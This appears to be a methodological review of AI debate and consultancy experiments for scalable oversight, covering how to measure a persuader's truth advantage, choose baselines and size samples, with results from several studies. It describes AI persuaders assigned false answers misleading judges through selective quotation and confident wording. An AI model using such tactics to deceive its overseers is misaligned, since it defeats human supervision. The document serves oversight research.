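Khan and colleagues had the same problem with the models of late 2023 and early 2024, mainly GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which often conceded even when explicitly told not to. Michael and colleagues had already found in 2023 that GPT-4 was weak at defending falsehoods. Judges are highly accurate when persuaders concede, but that accuracy would disappear on questions where the persuader itself couldn't identify the true answer.

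Their main remedy was to use hidden-passage questions with tempting wrong answers, but they also refined the instructions. Each persuader first restated its assigned answer, and before each argument, consultants had to write a private note reminding themselves not to concede. Small changes had surprising effects. After one minor rewording of the consultants' instructions, concessions affected an extra 3 per cent of the questions. Using a second model to criticise drafts made things worse, because its feedback sometimes called for improvements that were impossible when defending a false answer.

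Khan and colleagues gave both sides the same instructions and never told a persuader whether its answer was true. They had tried giving the false side extra help, such as tips on how to deceive, but judge accuracy went up, usually because a persuader that knew its answer was false was more likely to admit it. They also kept the instructions the same because different ones might produce differences in style that a judge could learn to recognise.

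They also changed how they chose between versions of the instructions. Picking the version with the highest judge accuracy would have rewarded persuaders for conceding when assigned the false answer, so they picked the version whose persuaders won most often across true and false answers combined. A persuader that gives up when assigned a false answer scores badly on that measure. Khan and colleagues also optimised the arguments themselves for persuasiveness, regardless of which answer was true.

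### Truth and the persuader's own view

A persuader that never concedes may still argue better for what it believes. A language model's belief can be defined as the answer it gives when asked neutrally. A capable model knows the answer to most short factual problems, so its belief nearly always matches the truth. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two for their language models. The truth advantage they report might be an advantage for whatever the model believes, which would help it argue for a falsehood it had picked up in training.

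*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates belief from truth by using questions with no established right answer. The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its view. They discarded questions on which any model changed its view when the question was reworded, which left 145. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

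All four models won more often when they argued for their own view, and the same was true in consultancy. Yet when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that went against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. So the models did not seem to put less effort into positions they didn't hold, at least not in ways that another model could detect.

The judge's own views may also explain the wins. The judge picked the same side of a question no matter who was arguing in about 78 per cent of its verdicts in consultancy and 85 per cent in debates where both sides wrote at once. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's views mattered a good deal. If the judge and the persuaders tend to share moral views, a model defending its own view is usually also defending the judge's, and it would win more often even if believing that view didn't improve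 its arguments. They also call their measure of belief relatively weak. The study makes an own-view advantage plausible for language models but doesn't establish one.

People make a better test because they get many of these questions wrong. In the fourth experiment of Jones and colleagues, human persuaders answered all the questions before learning which answers they had to defend, and the assignments did not depend on their own answers. The table shows how often the persuaders won in the final conversations, where the judge always started out disagreeing.

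| The persuader argued | Success with a true answer | Success with a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| for their own first answer | 56% | 43% |
| against their own first answer | 74% | 26% |

Belief alone doesn't explain these results, because the top row doesn't have the higher figure in both columns. On average, people did about as well arguing against their own first answer (48 per cent) as for it (50 per cent). The truth advantage was 48 points when they argued against their first answer and only 13 when they argued for it. They did worst with a false answer that they had rejected. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it mentally or socially hard to make a good case for something they think is false. Concessions don't explain much of the human truth advantage, which was about as large after the researchers removed them.

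That explanation doesn't cover the 74 per cent success rate of people who had first got the question wrong and then had to defend the right answer. The type of question may explain it. The persuader always opposed the judge, so a persuader arguing against their own first answer had started out with the same answer as the judge. When both had been wrong, the right answer may have been one that surprises people but convinces them once they hear it. Questions that both had got right may have had answers that are easy to see and hard to argue against. There were only 123 of these conversations across the four cells, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they show that a persuader can benefit from defending the truth without having believed it beforehand.

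### Track records

In repeated conversations, a persuader that has always been right earns trust, and the effect of this trust can be mistaken for an advantage of arguing for the truth. In the first experiment of Jones and colleagues, participants had four introductory conversations and learned the right answer after each one. One group's advisor was always right in these conversations, and another's was always wrong. In the first conversation, when neither advisor had a record, the truthful one changed people's minds 80 per cent of the time and the untruthful one 56 per cent, a gap of 24 points. By the fourth, the figures were 95 and 35 per cent, a gap of 60 points. Pooling these conversations would therefore attribute to the arguments an effect that came largely from reputation.

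To avoid this, Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage only in first conversations and in final conversations where a random draw had decided whether the answer was true, regardless of the advisor's record. That left 855 usable conversations out of 3,563.

An uneven mix of true and false answers can also hide an effect. In the fourth experiment, the researchers planned to test whether trust grew by comparing final conversations with first ones. But the persuader had a true answer in 80 per cent of the first conversations and about half of the final ones, which raised the success rate at the start. When the researchers compared only conversations with randomly drawn answers, a good record increased the language models' success rate from 74 to 90 per cent.

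The simplest protection is to assign the true or false answer at random, separately for every conversation, so that a judge can't use the persuader's record to predict whether its current answer is true. Feedback then does less harm, because a judge can learn from it only that the persuader is right about half the time. Khan and colleagues went further and gave their human judges no feedback after the initial training. If an experiment builds up a record on purpose, it matters whether the persuader can refer to it. Jones and colleagues kept all five conversations in the model's memory, so its messages to a participant could mention the times it had been right.

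### What a report should disclose

Readers can't tell from a success rate alone whether any of these problems affected it. A report on such an experiment should therefore state:

- how the experimenter assigned true and false answers, and whether each question ran both ways;
- the persuader's full instructions, and any difference between those for true and false answers;
- what judges knew about the persuader, including whether it was an AI, whether it had orders to defend an answer, and how often it would be wrong;
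- whether the persuader always opposed the judge's first answer, and how confident judges were beforehand on each side;
- how judges did on the same questions with no persuader and with a bare answer;
- how often the persuader conceded or failed to argue, separately for true and false answers and for each question, with results both including and excluding those cases;
- which questions the experimenter dropped, at what stage and for what reason;
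- which answer the persuader gives when asked neutrally, and how it performs on questions it gets wrong;
- how many conversations each judge had, what feedback she received, and the results for first conversations alone.

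## Computing the truth advantage and choosing a baseline

The *acceptance rate* is the share of conversations in which the judge ends on the assigned answer. Call it W_T when that answer is true and W_F when it is false. The truth advantage A is the difference between the two rates, and the lean toward the persuader L is how far their average lies above one half:

A = W_T − W_F

L = (W_T + W_F)/2 − 1/2

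If judges accept 80 per cent of true assigned answers and 60 per cent of false ones, the truth advantage A and the lean L are both 20 percentage points. The truth advantage is zero both for a judge who accepts everything and for one who ignores the conversation and tosses a coin, but the first has a lean of 50 points and the second has a lean of zero. Readers need both numbers to tell these judges apart.

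Papers more often publish *judge accuracy*, the share of cases in which the judge ends on the true answer. In a balanced consultancy with two possible answers, the conversion is easy. In half of the conversations the assigned answer is true, and the judge is right if she accepts it. In the other half it is false, and she is right if she rejects it. Her accuracy is therefore

½W_T + ½(1 − W_F) = ½ + A/2

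so A is twice the accuracy minus one. With an even split of true and false answers, for example, the consultancy accuracies of 73.5 and 56.7 per cent in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* correspond to truth advantages of 47 and 13 points. They reveal nothing about the lean, which cancels out of the formula.

The conversion fails when true and false answers are unequal in number. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on lie detection, warns that a judge who tends to believe people will seem good at spotting lies if most of the statements she hears are true. If a judge accepts 90 per cent of claims, whether true or false, and the persuader defends the truth 80 per cent of the time, she will be right in 74 per cent of cases even though the truth advantage is zero. Computing W_T and W_F separately avoids the problem.

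### Discernment and willingness to agree

The truth advantage can mislead when one group of judges is much more agreeable than another. If the agreeable judges are persuaded toward both true and false answers close to 100 per cent of the time, the gap between the two rates must be small, even if these judges can tell good arguments from bad ones fairly well.

Signal detection theory, which began in sensory psychology, deals with this by separating two things. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies it to fake news, where the two are a person's ability to tell true stories from false ones and her general tendency to call stories true. In a consultancy, we can imagine that every argument leaves the judge with some amount of felt support for the assigned answer. The amounts follow one bell curve for true answers and another, equally wide,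 for false ones. She accepts the answer whenever the support passes her personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves is called d′ ("d-prime"), and the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between them, is the criterion c:

d′ = z(W_T) − z(W_F)

c = −½[z(W_T) + z(W_F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. A negative c means the judge leans toward the persuader.

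Two judges who both have a d′ of 1 can have very different truth advantages. If one sets her threshold in the middle, she accepts 69 per cent of true answers and 31 per cent of false ones, for a truth advantage of 38 points. If the other sets a very low threshold, she accepts 98 per cent of true answers and 84 per cent of false ones, for a truth advantage of 14 points. They are equally discerning, but the truth advantage makes the second look much worse. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, raise this kind of objection to the difference scores that misinformation researchers use.

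So d′ is the better measure for comparing judges, persuaders or conditions whose leans differ. However, it depends on the assumption about bell curves, and it is infinite if either rate is 0 or 100 per cent, which happens often in small samples. A is easier to interpret, because it is how many more judges out of a hundred accept the answer when it is true than when it is false. Either measure shows whether the truth has an advantage, since d′ is zero exactly when A is.

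### What an ideal judge would do

Suppose a judge knows that a coin toss decided whether the persuader was assigned the true answer, starts with no opinion about the question, and updates her beliefs correctly. Let m be the probability she gives to the assigned answer after the conversation. Updating correctly means that the assigned answer is true in 70 per cent of the conversations that leave her at 70 per cent, and likewise for every other probability. She starts at one half, so her average final probability must also be one half, or E[m] = ½, where E is the average over all conversations.

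Of the conversations that end at a given m, a fraction m had a true assigned answer. Half of all conversations have a true assigned answer, so to average m over just those conversations, we weight each value by m and divide by one half. For false answers, we weight by 1 − m instead.

Average of m for true answers = 2E[m²]

Average of m for false answers = 2E[m(1 − m)] = 1 − 2E[m²]

The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so E[m²] ≥ (E[m])² = ¼, and the first average is at least one half. The two averages add up to one, so on average the judge moves as far away from false assigned answers as she moves toward true ones. Measured in probabilities, her truth advantage is 4E[m²] − 1, which is four times the variance of m. It is zero only if she always ends at one half, meaning that the arguments never change her mind. If she starts with opinions of her own that also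 match the frequencies, the same holds for the change from her starting point.

The first half of this result applies well beyond persuasion. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove that the probability a correct reasoner gives to the true state of affairs never falls on average, and rises unless her evidence is worthless. I. J. Good published a closely related result in 1965 and credited it to Turing. Francetich and Kreps give the example of a woman who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her die favours the five. If it does, four throws out of five will still show another number and slightly lower her estimate. But a five raises it enough that her average estimate after one throw is 10.064 per cent.

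The guarantee holds on average over all cases but can fail for a particular kind of case. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, give an example in which the true state comes in two varieties. The judge's confidence in the true state rises on average from 66.7 to 68.5 per cent, but for one variety it falls to 65.7 per cent. Some questions, such as those whose true answers sound absurd, will therefore have a negative truth advantage even with an ideal judge, so a single negative result is not evidence that anything is wrong.

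An ideal judge will also seldom be sure of a false answer. When a conversation leaves her more than 95 per cent sure of the assigned answer, that answer is false at most one time in twenty. Since true and false answers are assigned equally often, she can become that sure in at most about 5 per cent of the conversations where the assigned answer is false. Experimenters can check this directly if they collect the judge's probabilities.

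Suppose judges move 15 points toward the assigned answer on average, whether it is true or false. The truth advantage is zero, so the arguments gave them no usable information about which answer was right. An ideal judge's two shifts would cancel out, so the 15-point lean means the judges put too much trust in a persuader whose side was chosen by a coin toss. More generally, half the difference between the two shifts measures what judges learned, and half the sum measures their excess trust.

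This reading needs the judges' probabilities, because the answers they pick can lean toward the persuader's side even when they don't trust the persuader too much. Suppose a persuader's case is passable nine times out of ten and hopeless the rest of the time. An ideal judge gives the persuader's answer a 55 per cent chance of being true after a passable case and a 5 per cent chance after a hopeless one, for an average of 50 per cent. If she has to pick an answer, she will accept 99 per cent of the true ones and 81 per cent of the false ones. These average 90 per cent, which is a lean of 40 points. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) study when a persuader can benefit in this way from a judge who makes no mistakes.

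The conclusion about excess trust also depends on the judge knowing the odds. Suppose nobody tells her, and she assumes the persuader is an ordinary assistant that is right nine times out of ten. Its recommendation alone then raises her confidence in the answer from 50 to 90 per cent, whether the answer is true or false. Her shifts are equal and positive because she made a wrong assumption about the source, but she reasoned correctly from that assumption.

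Trust of this kind also shrinks the truth advantage. Suppose a typical argument for a true answer triples the odds in its favour, and a typical argument for a false one cuts them to a third. A judge who starts at 50 per cent ends at 75 or 25 per cent, a gap of 50 points. A judge who starts at 90 per cent ends at 96 or 75 per cent, a gap of only 21 points, although the arguments changed her odds by the same factors. When judges don't know the odds, comparing the change in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's probability) removes this effect.

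### One quiz, several verdicts

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026; also cited as Liu and colleagues) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its quiz experiment, run in February 2025, had 1,242 participants in the United States. About 350 were persuaders, and the rest were judges, who answered ten questions with two options each. A fifth of the judges worked alone, and the others chatted with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024). For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

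The persuader knew which answer was right, except on the forecasting questions. The judge knew only that her partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They had two to three minutes per question, and each had to send at least two messages. Bonuses of £10 went to the most accurate judges and the most successful human persuaders. The "illusion" questions were text questions that paired a real answer with an invented one, such as Port Vila and Port Alba for the capital of Vanuatu.

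Judges accepted 88.6 per cent of Claude's true answers and 45.7 per cent of its false ones, so A was 43 points and L was 17. Most of that apparent advantage for the truth could come from the judges' own accuracy. Judges working alone were right 70.2 per cent of the time, which would produce a gap of 40 points even if everyone ignored the persuader.

The obvious correction is to measure how far the persuader moved people from the accuracy they would have had without it. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points to 82.4 per cent when Claude defended the right answer, and fell by 15.1 points to 55.1 per cent when it defended the wrong one. By this measure, Claude was slightly more persuasive when defending the wrong answer.

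However, the two shifts had different maximum sizes. Without Claude, 29.8 per cent of judges' answers would have been wrong, so persuasion toward true answers could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, whereas persuasion toward false answers could lower it by up to 70.2. Claude achieved 41 per cent of the possible shift toward true answers and 22 per cent of the possible shift toward false ones, so by this measure it was nearly twice as persuasive when arguing for true answers.

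Economists call this last figure the persuasion rate. Jun and Lee (2024) define it in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*. When a newspaper endorses a party, for example, the rate is the share of readers who vote for that party among those who otherwise wouldn't have. Excluding readers who would have voted for the party anyway keeps them from diluting the measured effect. The simple calculation is exact only if the message drives nobody away. If some people reject an answer because the persuader recommended it, as judges who suspect a trick easily could, the calculated rate is a lower bound on the share of people the persuader won over.

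Jun and Lee also estimate what share of the people who ended on the answer the message argued for would have chosen a different one without it. For Claude, the share is about 15 per cent when that answer was true and 34 per cent when it was false. This is the figure to use if the concern is how many mistaken beliefs an AI system is responsible for.

### Why two of the published figures disagree

With only two options, accepting a true assigned answer is the same as being right, so the 88.6 per cent acceptance rate and the 82.4 per cent accuracy should be nearly identical. An appendix explains that they differ because of the forecasting questions. Nobody knew the answers to these during the experiment, so the persuader saw how the quantity had moved over the previous two weeks. Liu and colleagues counted a judge as accepting a "true" answer if she went along with that trend, but as accurate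 only if the forecast came true. The trend predicted the outcome for 14 of the 18 forecasting questions. The other four made up about 7 per cent of the quiz, enough to account for the six-point gap.

On those four questions, a persuader instructed to tell the truth was arguing for something false, so forecasts are a poor choice for this comparison. Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis without them, and separately without the 12 questions that more than 90 per cent of people got right on their own. The table shows these results and those from a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3.

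| Persuader and questions | A | Shift toward true / false answers | Share of possible shift, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, all questions | 43 points | 12.2 / 15.1 points | 0.41 / 0.22 |
| Claude, without forecasts | 54 points | 14 / 19 points | 0.70 / 0.24 |
| Claude, without the 12 easiest | 35 points | 15.3 / 10.9 points | 0.41 / 0.17 |
| DeepSeek v3, all questions | 41 points | 8.3 / 17.5 points | 0.34 / 0.23 |

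The shares in the second and third rows are approximate because they rest on solo accuracies inferred from the other figures. Dropping the easiest questions reverses the comparison of shifts, and persuasion toward the truth then produces the larger one. Nearly everyone already knows the answers to those easy questions, so persuaders have almost no room to improve accuracy on them but can still mislead people.

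### Choosing between the corrections

Whether to compare the shifts or the shares depends on who can be persuaded. Suppose everyone who doesn't already favour the assigned answer is equally likely to switch to it, whether that answer is true or false. The shares will then be equal, but the shifts will be larger toward false answers because more people start out right than wrong, so the shares are the fair comparison in this case.

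Suppose instead that judges either know the answer and never change it, or don't know and guess. A solo accuracy of 70 per cent then means that about 40 per cent know and 60 per cent guess. If guessers follow the persuader equally often whether it defends the true or the false answer, the shifts will be equal. The share will still be much higher for true answers, because everyone who starts out wrong is a guesser, while many who start out right can't be moved. Here the shifts are the fair comparison, and the shares exaggerate the truth advantage.

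Claude's overall results roughly fit the second story. The accuracy figures are what we would expect if guessers followed Claude about 71 per cent of the time when it was right and 75 per cent when it was wrong. On this reading, nearly all of the 43-point gap came from what judges already knew, and Claude's arguments were about equally effective either way. But the story becomes implausible when the forecasts are excluded. Solo accuracy on the remaining questions was about 80 per cent, which implies that about 40 per cent of judges were guessing, and judges accepted 40 per cent of the false answers. Either every guesser accepted Claude's false answer or, more plausibly, Claude persuaded some people to abandon answers they knew were right. The fair comparison then lies between the shifts and the shares, and the truth advantage of Claude's arguments lies between roughly nothing and a large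 effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that future experiments use questions on which solo accuracy is closer to 50 per cent, where the two corrections would agree.

The DeepSeek follow-up replaced the forecasts with finance and conspiracy questions, and had 559 participants and no human persuaders. Judges accepted 83.6 per cent of DeepSeek's true answers and 42.2 per cent of its false ones, a truth advantage of 41 points. On the trivia and illusion questions, which made up two thirds of the quiz, the rates were 91.9 and 34.7 per cent, an advantage of 57 points. Judges must therefore have accepted roughly 67 per cent of true answers and 57 per cent of false ones on the finance and conspiracy questions, an advantage of about 10 points. The overall advantage of 41 points is an average of these two results and does not represent either set of questions.

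On the trivia and illusion questions, the truth advantage was 61.5 points for the human persuaders and 54.0 for Claude. Signal detection analysis suggests that this gap mostly reflects judges' greater willingness to agree with Claude, since the criterion was −0.65 for Claude and −0.35 for the humans. Judges told true answers from false ones about equally well with either, with a d′ of 1.81 for Claude and 1.84 for the humans. In an analysis they treat as exploratory, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's greater success was partly associated with its heavier use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely". A persuader can add such confident wording to any answer, true or false.

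A also grew during the quiz, and by the tenth question it was about 10 points larger than at the start. Acceptance of Claude's false answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while acceptance of its true answers fell by only about 0.4, a decline that could be chance. Judges who had stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one accepted fewer of its answers afterwards (60.5 per cent, down from 72.6). Judges who had stayed as sure against a human persuader showed no such change.

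### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Some researchers have a reason to leave the truth advantage uncorrected. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) want to compare methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't check, and they argue that judge accuracy is the wrong score for this. If the AI could pick any answer and the judge always believed it, the judge would be highly accurate without supervising the AI at all, because current models mostly choose the right answer when left to themselves.

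They propose the *agent score difference*, which asks how much better the AI would do by arguing for the truth. Write p_T for the probability that the judge gives the assigned answer when it is true, and p_F for the probability when it is false. The score is

log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. A system trained to be believed would learn to tell the truth if this difference is positive and to lie if it is negative. The score should reflect what the judge already knew, because a lie she can see through unaided is a bad strategy for the AI.

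The logarithm has drawbacks. It depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.20 against 0.15 gives the same score as 0.80 against 0.60, although the gap is 5 percentage points in one case and 20 in the other. The score is also infinite if the judge gives a false answer zero probability. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore used a second version in their experiment, based on the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error. Their formula simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), twice the truth advantage in probabilities.

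That makes their results easy to translate. Their persuaders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek v3, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The questions were 100 grade-school math problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. Some persuaders had a calculator, but the judge did not.

| Method | Agent score difference | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
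| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

Reading a single argument barely changed the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but a conversation with a consultant removed most of it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interaction makes the judge especially vulnerable to manipulation. However, the instructions also differed. The researchers told the consultants that convincing the judge was their only goal and that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct. They told the persuaders in the single-argument condition to argue as well as they could, but also to look for a reading of the question on which their answer would be right. Part of the drop may therefore come from the wording of the instructions. The researchers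 also acknowledge that the sample was small and that they used only one weak judge.

They also estimate how an AI would behave if it chose its own side according to these scores. They use a formula common in models of learning, in which the probability of arguing for the truth is 1/(1 + e^(−D/β)), where D is the agent score difference and β sets how random the choice is. They set β to 1, so with a typical consultancy score of 0.33 the AI would argue for the truth 58 per cent of the time, and with a debate score of 1.4 it would do so 80 per cent of the time. A different β would change the percentages but not the order of the methods.

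The baseline matters more in a test of manipulation than in training. The test is meant to measure how the persuader changed the judge's beliefs, which requires knowing what she would have believed without the persuader.

### How many conversations it takes

With n_T conversations about true answers and n_F about false ones, the standard error of A is

√[W_T(1 − W_T)/n_T + W_F(1 − W_F)/n_F]

Suppose judges accept 60 of 100 true answers and 50 of 100 false ones. The truth advantage, A, is 10 points with a standard error of 7, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the persuader was equally convincing either way, because the data are also compatible with a truth advantage of more than 20 points. The eight-point difference that Jones and colleagues found after removing concessions narrowly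 missed significance, and the same caution applies to it.

To show that the two rates are roughly equal, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. She decides beforehand on a margin within which a truth advantage would be too small to matter, say 10 points in either direction. She then runs two tests, each at the 5 per cent level, to see whether she can rule out an advantage above +10 and one below −10. This is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for A lies entirely between −10 and +10. If the acceptance rates are near one half and the true difference is zero, she needs about 430 conversations on each side for an 80 per cent chance of passing. A margin of 5 points would take about 1,700 on each side, since halving the margin quadruples the number.

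These figures assume that every conversation is independent, but judges usually answer several questions and each question goes to several judges. If the truth advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment with 50 questions has a standard error of at least 4 points however many judges take part, and getting below that requires more questions. Analysts usually account for this dependence by treating questions and judges as random samples, or by resampling whole questions and whole judges when computing the confidence interval.

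Correcting for a baseline adds uncertainty. The difference between the shifts toward true and false answers is the sum of the two accuracies with a persuader minus twice the solo accuracy, so any error in the solo figure counts double. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the raw truth advantage of 43 points has a standard error of about 2. The difference between Claude's two shifts is −2.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 if we treat the groups as independent, and nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the 180 people who worked alone. We can't tell from these data whether Claude moved people further toward true answers or false ones, or rule out a difference of more than 5 points. For DeepSeek the difference is −9.2 points with a similar standard error, so its larger shift toward false answers is probably not due to chance, but people also had more room to move in that direction,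 which may explain it. An experimenter who plans to correct for a baseline should make the solo group at least as large as the others.

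## Results with human judges on hidden passages

Two experiments provide most of the evidence on how people judge arguments about a story they can't read. In both, judges were right more often after a debate than after hearing one persuader. Lone persuaders in both experiments had more success with true answers than with false ones, but they still often misled judges. The AI persuaders were models from 2023, so the results may not hold for current models.

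### Student debaters and GPT-4 in 2023

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University: 12 undergraduates from the debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. They took turns as persuader and judge, completing 413 sessions between February and August 2023. GPT-4 replaced the human persuaders in 163 of these sessions, but the judge was always a person.

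The judge stated a probability for each answer in every round, and her score at the end was

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave to the true answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. If she says 50 per cent and stops at once, she scores −1. Ignoring the charge for extra rounds, she scores −0.15 if she gave the true answer 90 per cent and −3.3 if she gave it 10 per cent. She gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. The charge discourages her from prolonging the session until she has seen most of the story. Persuaders scored the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their assigned answer.

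| Set-up | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human persuaders, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04, 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 20 points). The difference was still barely significant when the researchers allowed for differences in judges' skill. They had added consultancy only in June and GPT-4 only in July, so the judges had practised human debate the longest, which may have improved its results. With GPT-4 as the persuader, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

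Judges' scores were poor relative to their accuracy. In every set-up except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by answering 50 per cent and ending the session immediately. The penalty for extra rounds explains some of this, and overconfidence explains much of the rest. A judge who is right 74 per cent of the time and always reports 74 per cent confidence averages −0.83 before the penalty. If she always reports 95 per cent, she averages −1.18, because each mistake loses her more than four points. Judges in all four set-ups were overconfident when they gave an answer more than 90 per cent. At lower levels of confidence, they were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

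### True and false answers separately

Judges accepted 40 per cent of the false answers that human persuaders defended. They were right in 74 per cent of human consultancies overall, so if persuaders defended true and false answers equally often, judges accepted about 88 per cent of the true ones. Even a split of 56 consultancies to 40, in either direction, would put that figure between 84 and 94 per cent. When GPT-4 was the persuader, judges accepted 74 per cent of its true answers and 13 per cent of its false ones.

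The table converts these figures into the truth advantage and the lean toward the persuader. The standard errors, in brackets, assume an even split and independent sessions.

| Persuader | W_T | W_F | Truth advantage | Lean toward the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 40% | 48 points (8.5) | 14 points (4) |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 61 points (9) | −6.5 points (4.5) |

GPT-4's truth advantage was 13 points larger than people's, but that difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so the data are compatible with anything from an 11-point difference in the opposite direction to a 37-point difference in this one. The experiment therefore can't show whether arguing for the true answer helped one kind of persuader more than the other. It would have needed about seven times as many consultancies to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points. The two leans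 differ clearly, by about 20 points with a standard error of 6, so people were better than GPT-4 at getting judges to agree with them, and most of that difference came from false answers.

Judges did better when GPT-4 was lying. Michael and colleagues suggest that its clumsy lies were easy to recognize, while its honest arguments never quite removed judges' doubts. GPT-4 was also a poor advocate. It supplied 169 characters of new quotation per round, against 402 from human consultants, and about a quarter of the text it quoted was repeated. Judges learned to ask it about the other answer or for a summary of the whole story, and its replies often revealed that it was lying. Some of GPT-4's 61-point truth advantage therefore reflects how badly it defended false answers.

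### GPT-4-Turbo and trained judges

Khan and colleagues used a stronger persuader, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. Every session had three rounds and at most 900 words of argument. A lone persuader could use up to 300 words per round, and each debater could use up to 150.

The researchers hired 30 fluent English speakers through a platform for vetted workers and paid them $35 an hour. The judges first practised on 24 easier questions about magazine articles and saw the right answers afterwards. They then judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers dropped people whose verdicts agreed least with everyone else's or whose written explanations were poor, which left 21. They didn't select judges by accuracy because anyone supervising an AI system on questions beyond human knowledge would have no answer key. They later found that ranking the judges by agreement gave much the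 same order as ranking them by accuracy.

After five weeks of trial experiments, the final test began in December 2023. It used 47 questions and produced 953 judgments. In half of the set-ups, judges read a finished transcript. In the consultancy transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions on their behalf. In the other half, judges put their own questions to the persuaders. Judges were right in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies, and they did significantly better in debate both with and without live questions. Asking their own questions made no difference to judges' accuracy in debate, which surprised the researchers.

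An accuracy of 78 per cent in consultancy means a truth advantage of 56 points. The standard error would be about 4 points if all the judgments were independent, but they cover only 47 questions, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Khan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in consultancy to persuaders with false answers, so judges must have scored below the overall accuracy of 78 per cent when the answer was false. This means they accepted more than 22 per cent of false answers. They can't have accepted more than 44 per cent, because the overall accuracy would then have been below 78 per cent even if they had accepted every true answer. The lean toward the persuader was therefore between zero and 22 points.

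A few months earlier, GPT-4 had persuaded the student judges to accept only 13 per cent of its false answers. GPT-4-Turbo was more persuasive with false answers, and judges no longer tended to side against the persuader, yet the truth advantage was about as large as before (56 points, compared with 61). The judges, questions and sampling method all differed, so the comparison is rough. A smaller experiment on 32 other questions gave consistent results. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo in consultancy, and judges' accuracy differed less between their true and false answers.

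Judges also differed widely in how well they resisted false answers from a lone persuader. They differed much less when the answer was true or when they were judging debates. A truth advantage measured in consultancy therefore depends partly on how well the particular judges question someone who may be hiding something.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy in debate than in consultancy. Judges of debates tended to be underconfident. They were at least 75 per cent sure of 65 per cent of their verdicts on finished debates, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. Whatever the confidence cut-off, the verdicts that met it were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

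### Why judges accepted false answers

Both teams reviewed the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. The table shows the most common causes in consultancy. A session could have several causes. A dash means the team had no such category.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get the decisive evidence out of the persuader | 52% | 74% |
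| Judge's own intuition misled her | 24% | 3% |
| Judge missed something in front of her | 20% | 11% |
| Persuader with the true answer used the evidence badly | 20% | 13% |
| Judge trusted the persuader without plausible evidence | – | 14% |
| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 8% | – |

The first column covers only about 25 wrong verdicts, so 52 per cent is about 13 sessions. Still, the two teams agree on the main cause. The persuader chose quotations that fitted its answer and left out those that would have refuted it, and the judge failed to find out what was missing. A judge who asks for evidence against the answer and gets none can't tell whether the persuader is hiding it or none exists.

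Rhetoric seems to have mattered much less, although this kind of analysis may understate its effect. A researcher who has read the story can easily see which paragraph the persuader left out, but it is harder to tell from a transcript whether a confident tone changed someone's mind.

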